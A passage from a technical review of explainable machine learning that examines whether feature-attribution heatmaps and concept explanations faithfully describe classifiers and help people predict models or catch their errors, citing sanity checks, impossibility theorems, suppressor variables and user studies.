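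Fleisher says that we are in roughly the same position with stand-ins as with scientific models in general, since we often have no other way to understand complex things. But researchers can test a stand-in for a network more easily than a model of how bats evolved, because they can run the network on as many altered photographs as they like. It is therefore reasonable to expect them to check. Fleisher concedes that many current uses of these methods may not be well supported, partly because different methods often disagree about which features matter most.

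### Explanations as summary statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, make a more deflationary proposal. They think that the resemblance between these methods' outputs and the explanations people give each other is superficial. In their view, the outputs are summary statistics. An average reduces a large set of data to one number, and an attribution similarly reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers:

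F(f, D, x) = (s₁, …, s_k)

Here f is the model, D is a data distribution, x is one input and the s values are the summary. SHAP, LIME and gradients all fit this definition, but so do a model's error rate and measures of its fairness. A statistic of a model can therefore fit the definition without explaining anything.

Bordt and colleagues care whether a statistic has an interpretation, meaning a clear relation to an intuitive idea that matters to people. They describe two ways to argue that it does. One is to show that different attempts to define the idea agree, as in the 1930s, when several definitions of "computable" turned out to be equivalent. The other is to list the properties any definition should have and prove that only one definition has them all.

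Feature attribution does badly on both counts, since its methods give different scores and more than one can satisfy the same axioms. Counterfactual explanations do better because it is clear which question they answer and that the answer applies to only one input.

Even statistics with a clear interpretation are easy to misread. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis is true, but people often take it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Similarly, people assume that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant to the prediction. Bordt and colleagues conclude that most current methods will mainly help experts, and that no single statistic is likely to capture anything as broad as "trust" or "understanding". Someone who wants to know whether a model is fair should use a measure of fairness instead of inferring it from a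 heatmap.

Bordt and colleagues are closer to van Fraassen than they seem, because they want researchers to specify which question a method answers, which is also the first step in his analysis. They differ from Páez mainly in expecting most users to need training before they can understand the numbers.

### When a satisfying answer is wrong

If the person asking helps determine what counts as relevant, any satisfying story might seem to be an explanation. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection to van Fraassen in 1987, pointing out that his formal theory doesn't restrict the relevance relation R. Someone could define R as "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. A software company could likewise define a relevant reason as one that reassures customers, and then any comforting truth about birds would explain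 the network's output.

Van Fraassen can reply that background knowledge limits which relations are acceptable, and modern science rules out astral influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this reply plausible but notes that it gives little guidance when scientists agree on the facts but disagree about whether a theory explains them. Neural network researchers are often in this position. They can agree on every weight in a network and every score in a heatmap and still disagree about whether the heatmap explains the label.

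Another of van Fraassen's examples suggests a better way to limit R. Someone builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will have a certain length, and van Fraassen takes this to show that a shadow can explain a tower's height in the right context. Critics respond that the builder's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. A person's interests can determine whether they want a cause or a purpose, but not what the cause was. Likewise, the developer can ask what caused the network's output, but if the twigs caused it, "because of the eye ring" is a wrong answer even if it satisfies the developer.

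Treating understanding as an ability is another safeguard, because users then have to do more than feel that they understand. A user who believes the eye-ring story will make wrong predictions about photographs that show the ring without the twigs, or the twigs without the ring. The test has to include such photographs to reveal that the story is false.

Being able to predict is also not quite the same as having an explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* points out that people can predict how something will behave without being able to make their knowledge explicit, as science requires. A birder who has used an identification app for ten years may know which photographs it will get wrong and still be unable to tell a novice why.

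## Do attributions report what the model has learned?

People who use heatmaps to check a model usually take a bright patch to mean that the model learned to rely on that patch. If they are right, a network that has learned something else, or nothing at all, should produce a different heatmap. Researchers have been testing this since 2018. Most results count against heatmaps, though some of the tests are weaker evidence than they first seemed.

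### Heatmaps of networks that know nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. After each step they made a new heatmap for the same image, such as a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. A network with random weights cannot recognise juncos, so a heatmap that stays the same probably does not reflect what the trained network had learned.

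Plain gradients changed, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced almost the same picture throughout. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. For one network, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. Its heatmaps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

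The result for integrated gradients was mixed. The outline of the junco stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. When they ranked the pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs, the ranking stayed similar to the original. When they kept the signs instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

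This happens because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose an invented picture has four pixels, (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), and the baseline is black. Average gradients of (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, −0.6) give scores of (0, 0, 0.36, −0.48). Random gradients of (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5, 0.3) give (0, 0, −0.45, 0.24). Both heatmaps are blank where the picture is black and strong where it is bright, but the signs are swapped. Someone who looks only at the strength of the colours will mostly see the original picture again.

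Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures had biased the test. If a picture contains one digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing any network could respond to. A random network's heatmap could highlight it too, so it may resemble the trained network's heatmap even if both are correct. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of the picture. In one, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from a fixed group of five categories that included espresso. In their examples, the heatmaps of untrained networks covered both photographs, while those of the trained network covered only the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed this test as well as plain gradients did.

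Guided backpropagation heatmaps can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But for an ordinary photograph of one bird, a user still could not tell from the heatmap whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and suggest comparing methods on each task separately.

### Twelve heatmaps of one heartbeat

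Methods that do depend on the weights can still disagree with each other. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. They used 873,710 recordings and trained ten networks, each from different random starting weights, for each of nine diagnostic classes, such as atrial fibrillation. The networks were accurate, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every class. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

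For the same network and the same heartbeat, methods with similar formulas often agreed, with a correlation of 0.96 for the closest pair. Methods from different families produced heatmaps that had little in common. The methods measure different things, so this disagreement does not show that any of them is wrong. But a doctor who sees one heatmap cannot tell that another standard method would have highlighted a different part of the beat. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company required to explain a decision could exploit such disagreement to give whatever explanation it likes.

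Arends and colleagues next compared heatmaps from the same method across the ten training runs. The average correlation was 0.29 for the least consistent method and 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They count this variation against the methods, citing the axiom of implementation invariance, but that axiom covers only networks that compute the same function. Networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions. These ten may have learned different signs of the same condition, just as the two bird networks apparently learned different field marks, and if so, accurate heatmaps should differ.

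*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes this to collinear features, which largely duplicate each other. No ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete. If an eye ring and a wingbar always appear together, one network may rely on the ring and another on the wingbar. A ranking shared by both networks must then misdescribe one of them or leave the two marks unranked.

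Two further tests on the heart traces gave conflicting results. When the researchers randomised the weights of one network, most methods' heatmaps lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some. The researchers also altered the 30% of each trace that a method had scored highest. The AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than chance, when SmoothGrad chose the parts to alter, but only to 0.92 when Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM's heatmaps therefore depended on the weights but highlighted parts of the trace that had little effect on the networks' performance. SmoothGrad's highlighted parts that had a large effect, even though they kept some resemblance to the originals after randomisation. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a method would pass the other.

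### What a score can't reveal about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what a user can work out about a model from its attributions alone. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's score. Their main theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

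Completeness has its usual meaning, that the scores Φ_j add up to the change in output from the baseline, except that there may be several baseline inputs X, whose outputs are averaged:

Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

This version of linearity applies to models that add up separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p). It requires feature j to get the score it would get if f_j were the whole model.

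Suppose income is the only feature, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Here are two possible models:

A(t) = t

B(t) = min(3t, 2 − t)

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so every method that satisfies completeness gives income a score of 1 in both cases. But a little more income would raise A's output and lower B's, which peaks at t = 0.5 and then declines. A third model, min(t, 1 − t), outputs 0 at both points, so income gets a score of 0 even though a small change in it would alter the output. Linearity extends these results to models with more features, since adding functions of the other features leaves income's score unchanged.

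The general proof works the same way. However a model behaves near the applicant, one can change its behavior between the applicant and the baseline until the attribution equals any chosen number. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, and a baseline at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

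The theorem itself concerns a user who has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts", by any rule based on the attribution. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the corresponding lowest probability for the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

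A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 1/2 for both, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does. This is a worst-case result. Someone who knows that the lender's score never falls as income rises can rule out model B, and the attribution may then be useful.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on real networks, trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions were about small changes. On the images, every method was close to chance. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few users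 would ask about a single pixel, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a heatmap can highlight the right region.

A method without completeness can still have this problem. The box-based method of Taimeskhanov and Garreau is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. But it scores each feature by an average output, which does not show whether the model's output would rise or fall if the feature's value changed.

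The more reliable approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a feature can vary over a range of width δ, the output cannot change faster than L per unit, and the user cares about differences of at least ε. If the output differs by ε at some point in the range, it must also differ at nearby points, over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. Each random query has a chance of landing there, so n queries detect the difference with probability

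1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries are enough to detect it 90% of the time, and the method never flags a feature that makes no difference. The number of queries rises steeply when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee for a watermark of ten pixels would take about 20,000 queries. They present this as a method that certainly works, and they expect better ones for models with more structure.

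### Age and blood pressure

An attribution can also mislead even when it describes the model correctly. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to adjust for age to tell whether a reading is high. Age is then a suppressor, meaning that it improves the prediction even though it is unrelated to the disease.

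With invented numbers, suppose the normal reading is 90 plus half the patient's age, and the model's score is the excess over normal:

score = reading − 0.5 × age − 90

A 30-year-old with a reading of 130 scores 25, and a 70-year-old with the same reading scores 5. If the baseline is a 50-year-old with a normal reading of 115, integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute +15 to the 70-year-old's reading and −10 to their age. A doctor could easily conclude from the −10 that old age protects against the disease, although the disease is equally common at every age.

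The simplest case has two features. The target Y is independent of X₂, and

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds the two features, which cancels X₂ and recovers Y exactly, so both features have a weight of 1. If X₂ is 3 and Y is 1, then X₁ is −2, and with a baseline of zero the attributions are −2 and 3. If Y is −1 instead, X₁ is −4 and the attributions are −4 and 3. X₂ gets the same score whether Y is 1 or −1, and in the first case it gets a larger score than X₁, the feature that contains the information about Y.

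Suppressors matter in noisier data too. In another of their examples, X₁ is the target plus noise, and X₂ is only noise correlated with the noise in X₁. The best linear model gives X₂ a weight equal to −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of X₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in X₁ and X₂. If the standard deviations are equal and c is 0.9, the weight of X₂ is nine-tenths the size of the weight of X₁, even though X₂ looks useless.

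Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. They list plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that lack it. Counterfactual explanations lack it too, so the problem isn't limited to methods that divide credit among features. Switching to a simple model doesn't remove the problem, since both models above are linear. Deletion tests don't detect it either. Removing X₂ makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives X₂ a high score looks faithful.

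They prefer methods such as Pattern, which relates the model's output to each feature separately across the data. When X₁ = Y − X₂, the output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, so X₂ scores zero. That score is right for a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but less helpful to a developer who needs to know that the model will fail if the hospital stops recording patients' ages.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

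The horse pictures with a photographer's watermark persuaded many people that heatmaps reveal what a model has learned. But that study did not compare the model with others for which the watermark was uninformative. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that comparison with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They prepared three versions of the collection:

- In the informative version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
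- In the uninformative version, it appeared on half of each.
- In the third version, there was no watermark.

They trained 25 networks on each version, using five divisions of the data and five sets of starting weights. Networks trained on different versions learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar pictures, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Those trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both tests.

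The researchers then took test pictures with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with settings used in the horse study. For each heatmap, they divided the average size of the scores on the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that a watermark pixel got twice as much importance as a typical pixel. These are the average ratios for cat pictures with the watermark:

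| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation (ε) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation (αβ) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the ratios for the same area were all between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector, which uses no information from any network, gave a ratio of 1.79 with the watermark.

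The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A user who saw a bright watermark in one of these heatmaps would have had almost no way to tell whether the network was using it as a shortcut.

The 3% figure excludes the networks that had never seen a watermark. With those included, training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation, mainly because the watermark received its highest attribution scores in those networks. Those scores would mislead anyone looking for shortcuts, but they may describe the networks accurately. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures of each animal had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark disturbed their predictions. A more direct test would measure how much the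 watermark changes each network's score for each picture and compare that change with the attribution.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but in most cases integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. The researchers infer that these methods respond strongly to the raw pixel values. For methods that compare the picture with a baseline of all zeros, this is partly because zero now means white, which puts a pale watermark closer to the baseline.

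A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, varied the brightness of whole pictures. For four of the five methods, the importance assigned to brightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training. Both experiments used small convolutional networks and the methods' default settings, so larger networks might behave differently.

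### What the absolute values hide

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before computing the ratios because they wanted to measure general importance rather than evidence for a particular animal. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that, for integrated gradients, the signs changed almost immediately when the weights were randomized, while the absolute values stayed similar. The signs may therefore contain much of the method's information about a network.

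Suppose a watermark covers four pixels. Their attribution scores might be +2, +2, +2 and +2 in a network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog", and +2, −2, +2 and −2 in a network that has learned to cancel it out. The average absolute value is 2 in both cases, but the totals are 8 and 0. Signed totals might have separated the informative watermark from the uninformative one much better than the published ratios did.

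The experiment's conclusion is therefore secure only for heatmaps that show the size of the scores but not their sign. It doesn't establish that the methods' full output contains so little about training. However, including the signs would not solve the problem of suppressors. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the suppressor's score was +3 whether the target was 1 or −1, and the plus sign doesn't show that the suppressor is uninformative.

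### The function, the world and the task

Defenders of attribution can reply that an attribution is meant to describe the model's function, not the world. Sarpong and Commey point out that gradients, and therefore integrated gradients, depend only on the model's input-output behaviour. If someone changes the 70-year-old's age to 50 in the file and leaves the blood pressure alone, the model's score rises by 10. Actual ageing also raises the patient's normal blood pressure, and the two effects cancel. On this view, the attribution of −10 is correct, and the doctor who reads it as a fact about the disease is mistaken.

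Haufe and colleagues largely accept this description of what the methods do. They object to people using the scores to find shortcuts, discover causes of disease and choose treatments, because these uses all require facts about the data that the function alone does not contain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a brain region that a heatmap marks as important for predicting a neurological disease. Researchers typically discuss such a region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease, but it may be neither.

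The reply answers the argument from suppressors well, but it does not answer the impossibility theorem, which is entirely about the function. Models A and B behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still get the same score. The reply also does not justify a heatmap that stays the same when random weights produce a different function, unless the two functions happen to respond to the same part of the picture.

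A better defence is to judge each method by a stated task, as several of the critics recommend. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor who wants to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants a list of unused features to remove. No single set of scores can answer all three questions. Even the developer's question, which is only about the function, is hard to answer, because a score of zero does not prove that a feature is unused.

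A developer who wants to find out whether the bird network's label depends on the mesquite twigs can paint out the twigs in many photographs and run the network on each. A heatmap could save time by suggesting where to paint, but the cat and dog experiment suggests that it may favour bright, sharp-edged things. It could easily highlight a white flower beside the bird and miss the dull brown twigs that produced the label.

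## Do explanations help people predict a model and catch its errors?

Even an accurate heatmap is useful only if people can do something with it. The most direct test is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input, often with an explanation, and guesses the model's output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also describes counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes a feature to get a different output. Philosophers who treat understanding as an ability would count success at either task as a sign of understanding.

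### Predicting the label, the truth or the mistake

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted 32 studies of explanations by what participants had to work out. For an input x, this could be the model's label ŷ, the correct label y, or whether the model has made a mistake:

z = 1 if ŷ ≠ y, and 0 otherwise

Forward simulation tests whether people can work out the model's prediction. Studies of decision-making show people the prediction and ask them for the correct label, as when a doctor sees a program's diagnosis and then gives her own. If there are only two labels, anyone who knows the prediction and whether it is wrong also knows the correct label, so catching the model's errors amounts to deciding correctly.

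*CoAX* (2026) treats forward simulation as necessary for people and AI to work together effectively. But an expert birder can reject a wrong label without knowing why the network gave it. Some researchers also ask people whether they feel they understand a model, but people can be wrong about that.

A forward simulation test, in which people predict a model's outputs, has to keep them from scoring well by doing the task themselves. If a network names 95% of birds correctly, an expert can predict 95% of its labels by naming the birds. Researchers therefore often choose test pictures so that the network mislabels half of them, which lowers this strategy's score to 50%.

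### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for three forward simulation experiments:

- One network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- Another sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts could not tell apart by shape.
- A third often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

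Participants saw five pictures with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures. They did this three times. Most groups saw heatmaps with the first five pictures, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a heatmap might give away the label. The researchers scored each method by its usefulness:

usefulness = accuracy after training with heatmaps ÷ accuracy after training without them

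For the huskies and wolves, people trained with Grad-CAM got 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% right in the three tests, while people trained without heatmaps got 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. On average, the Grad-CAM group's accuracy was 1.34 times that of the group without heatmaps. SmoothGrad (1.20) and occlusion (1.22), which covers parts of a picture and measures how the score changes, also helped significantly. Plain gradients reached only 1.06 on this task but were among the best methods for the leaves, at 1.13. For the foxes, no method did better than training without heatmaps.

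A method's score on a deletion test of faithfulness did not predict its usefulness. If anything, the higher-scoring methods were less useful. But there were only six methods, and their heatmaps also looked different, so this is weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to users.

Colin and colleagues thought the foxes were hard because the highlighted regions looked very similar in both species. As with the vireo's eye ring, a heatmap can show which region mattered without showing what the network responded to there.

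### Deciding whether a label is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay people judged whether a network's labels were correct. This tests whether people catch errors, not whether they can predict the network. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. One kind of heatmap came from a program that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the network.

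The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, or from its 120 dog breeds. Two-thirds had wrong labels, and half of those were wrong because the researchers had slightly altered the pictures to fool the network. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Extra information | All categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
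| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Similar pictures could help users spot a mistake. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, users could see that real lorikeets have a different colour pattern. With dogs, the similar pictures often showed a breed that looked almost the same as the correct one, which seems to have persuaded people to accept wrong labels.

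The results were more favourable when only unaltered pictures were counted, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs. Across all categories, accepting labels by a confidence threshold gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw only the label and the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps did better, reaching up to 88.8%. But people given heatmaps made without using the network also beat the threshold by a wide margin, so the benefit need not come from learning about the network. For the dogs, only people shown similar pictures beat the threshold, with 82.9% accuracy against 81.1%.

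Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three common measures of whether a heatmap highlights the right object. The correlations were never higher than 0.22.

### How correct does a heatmap have to be?

Those experiments compared methods that differ in many ways, and people could use what they already knew about animals. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using made-up data and a pretend AI. Each input was a jagged curve of 200 points containing either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide, hidden among random ups and downs of a similar size. The pretend AI always classified the curve by this peak or valley, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation was.

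The explanation was a heatmap over one stretch of the curve. For one group, it covered the added feature completely, apart from some noise to make it look realistic. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways to cover 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. People still had to check whether the highlighted stretch contained a peak or a valley, so the heatmap alone didn't reveal the answer.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for another 20 curves, with heatmaps but no feedback. Random guessing would get half of them right on average.

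| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The further drop between 70% and 55% was too small to matter by the researchers' standard of two extra errors in 20. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data are compatible with no loss of accuracy or with a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%.

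Scores varied widely among the 51 people who had fully correct heatmaps. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than chance. Nobody in the 70% or 55% groups got more than 15 right. A 70% heatmap still covered 21 of the feature's 30 points, so much of the peak or valley remained highlighted. People may have had trouble learning the rule in the first place. During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance, and it did so by the seventh curve.

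Only 12 of the 23 people who predicted successfully could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, such as an overall trend in the curve, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people may have learned something they couldn't put into words, or found a way to use the heatmaps without working out what the AI was doing. Across all four groups, another 23 people mentioned only the highlighted areas and nothing about the curve underneath.

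People's own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

Every participant saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. Colin and colleagues had included groups who saw maps unrelated to the network, and those groups scored between 0.94 and 1.02, close to the score with no heatmap. Real heatmaps can also be wrong in more ways than being shifted sideways, and real models rarely follow such a simple rule.

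### Why catching errors takes outside knowledge

Baer and colleagues chose a task about which people had no prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues had already proved two results about what explanations can achieve when a person has no intuitions about the task, meaning no relevant knowledge or beliefs, right or wrong.

An explanation can help a person predict a model's label when the label is hidden. Both come from the model, so the explanation can provide information about the label.

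The negative result concerns a person who can already see the label. An explanation computed from the model alone can't improve this person's judgement of what the correct label is or whether the model is wrong. The argument goes as follows:

1. A program computes the explanation from the model and the input.
2. The explanation therefore contains no information about the correct label beyond what is already in the model and the input.
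3. The model's label is, by assumption, the best guess at the correct label that anyone could extract from the model.
4. A person with no knowledge of the task has nothing to add, so the best policy is to accept every label, with or without the explanation.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and uses a model to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether that association is correct.

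The same thing could happen with the bird network. Suppose it mislabels ten of 100 photographs. Its heatmaps highlight twigs in 20 of them, including eight of the errors, and the bird in the other 80, including two. A birder knows that a perch is weak evidence of a species, so she checks those 20 and finds most of the errors. The alien sees the same heatmaps but has no more reason to distrust the twigs than the bird.

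The birder is judging whether the model used the right information, or its relevance. People can also judge whether the model used the information in the right way, which Chen and colleagues call mechanism. For instance, if a model predicts that a person will reoffend partly because they have more education, someone may doubt the prediction.

Explanations can also give people new intuitions. In one collection of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. This surprising cue makes sense because the hotels were in Chicago and people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details, such as the neighbourhood.

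The negative result depends heavily on the third step. Many classifiers compute a confidence score, and labels with low scores are usually wrong more often. Someone who knows nothing about birds could use the scores to decide which labels to send to an expert. Chen and colleagues exclude this by treating the model as a function that returns only a label. They also consider one new input at a time, so the result doesn't cover what people might learn from seeing many predictions with the correct answers. Nor does it apply to explanations that use test results, such as "When 'Chicago' is an important word, the model is right 90% of the time." They recommend adding such information.

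In one experiment, 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, given the person's age and education. Participants also saw a prediction and a highlighted feature, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B" to remove any intuitions about them. These participants agreed with the supposed AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

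Another comparison used the 70 participants who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. They agreed with 90.7% of predictions when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% of the same predictions when it highlighted age. The prediction itself had a much larger effect than the explanation. Agreement fell to 25% or less when the AI predicted a low income for a highly educated young person or a high income for an older person with little schooling.

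The experiment measured how often people agreed with the AI. It couldn't measure whether their answers were correct, because the people whose incomes they judged were invented. It shows that intuitions affect whether people accept a prediction, but not that intuitions help them catch errors. Chen and colleagues say the experiment doesn't directly validate their theorems. An explanation that fits people's mistaken intuitions could also make them trust a bad prediction.

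### Concepts compared with heatmaps

If heatmaps fail because they show only where to look, explanations that also show what to look for should do better. *CRAFT* (2022) tested this by running Colin and colleagues' three experiments with concepts that a program had found inside the network. The program cuts photographs into small crops and records one layer's activity for each crop in a table A. It then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

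A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, a pattern of activity that recurs across crops. U records how strongly each crop contains each concept. The program varies the strength of each concept to see which ones affect the output most. Users see typical crops for the important concepts and maps of where those concepts occur in a picture. ACE is an earlier method of finding concepts.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
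|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Concepts (ACE) | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Concepts (CRAFT) | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT did much better than any heatmap on the huskies and wolves, where its users predicted more than 90% of the network's labels in every test. Its lead on the leaves was tiny, and it did worse than no explanation on the foxes. The fox result counts against the idea that people had failed on that task only because heatmaps don't show what the network responds to. ACE, another concept-based method, was no better than an average heatmap, so CRAFT's advantage doesn't extend to concept-based explanations in general. All four researchers who designed the original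 experiments also helped to develop CRAFT.

Testing people is slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. A language model read about a text classifier's task, saw examples of its labels with the concepts behind them, and then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts. Running about 24,000 variations with one language model cost around $7. The factorisation that CRAFT uses ranked first, and two older statistical methods did worse than giving no explanation. However, explanations clearly improved predictions only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with codes such as "Class_0". With the real names, the language model seemed to ignore the concepts and classify the texts itself. The researchers also had no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

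Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the test with different language models and added feature attributions and written justifications. With three of the four language models, every type of explanation helped only slightly, though concepts helped most clearly. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task description and the class names predicted more than 70% of the classifier's labels. The classifier was wrong about half of these texts, so always giving the correct answer would have matched only 50% of its labels. To reach 70%, the language model must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any explanation.

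The content of the concepts hardly seemed to matter. When the classifier sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its main concept for "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that label, yet predictions were equally accurate with both methods.

Hiding the class names caused a different problem. The researchers invented an explanation that gave the real class name as the concept, so that "Class_0" came with the concept "surgeon". It beat every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Rankings from such tests may therefore partly reflect how well an explanation reveals the hidden names. The language models were fairly small and didn't reason step by step, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

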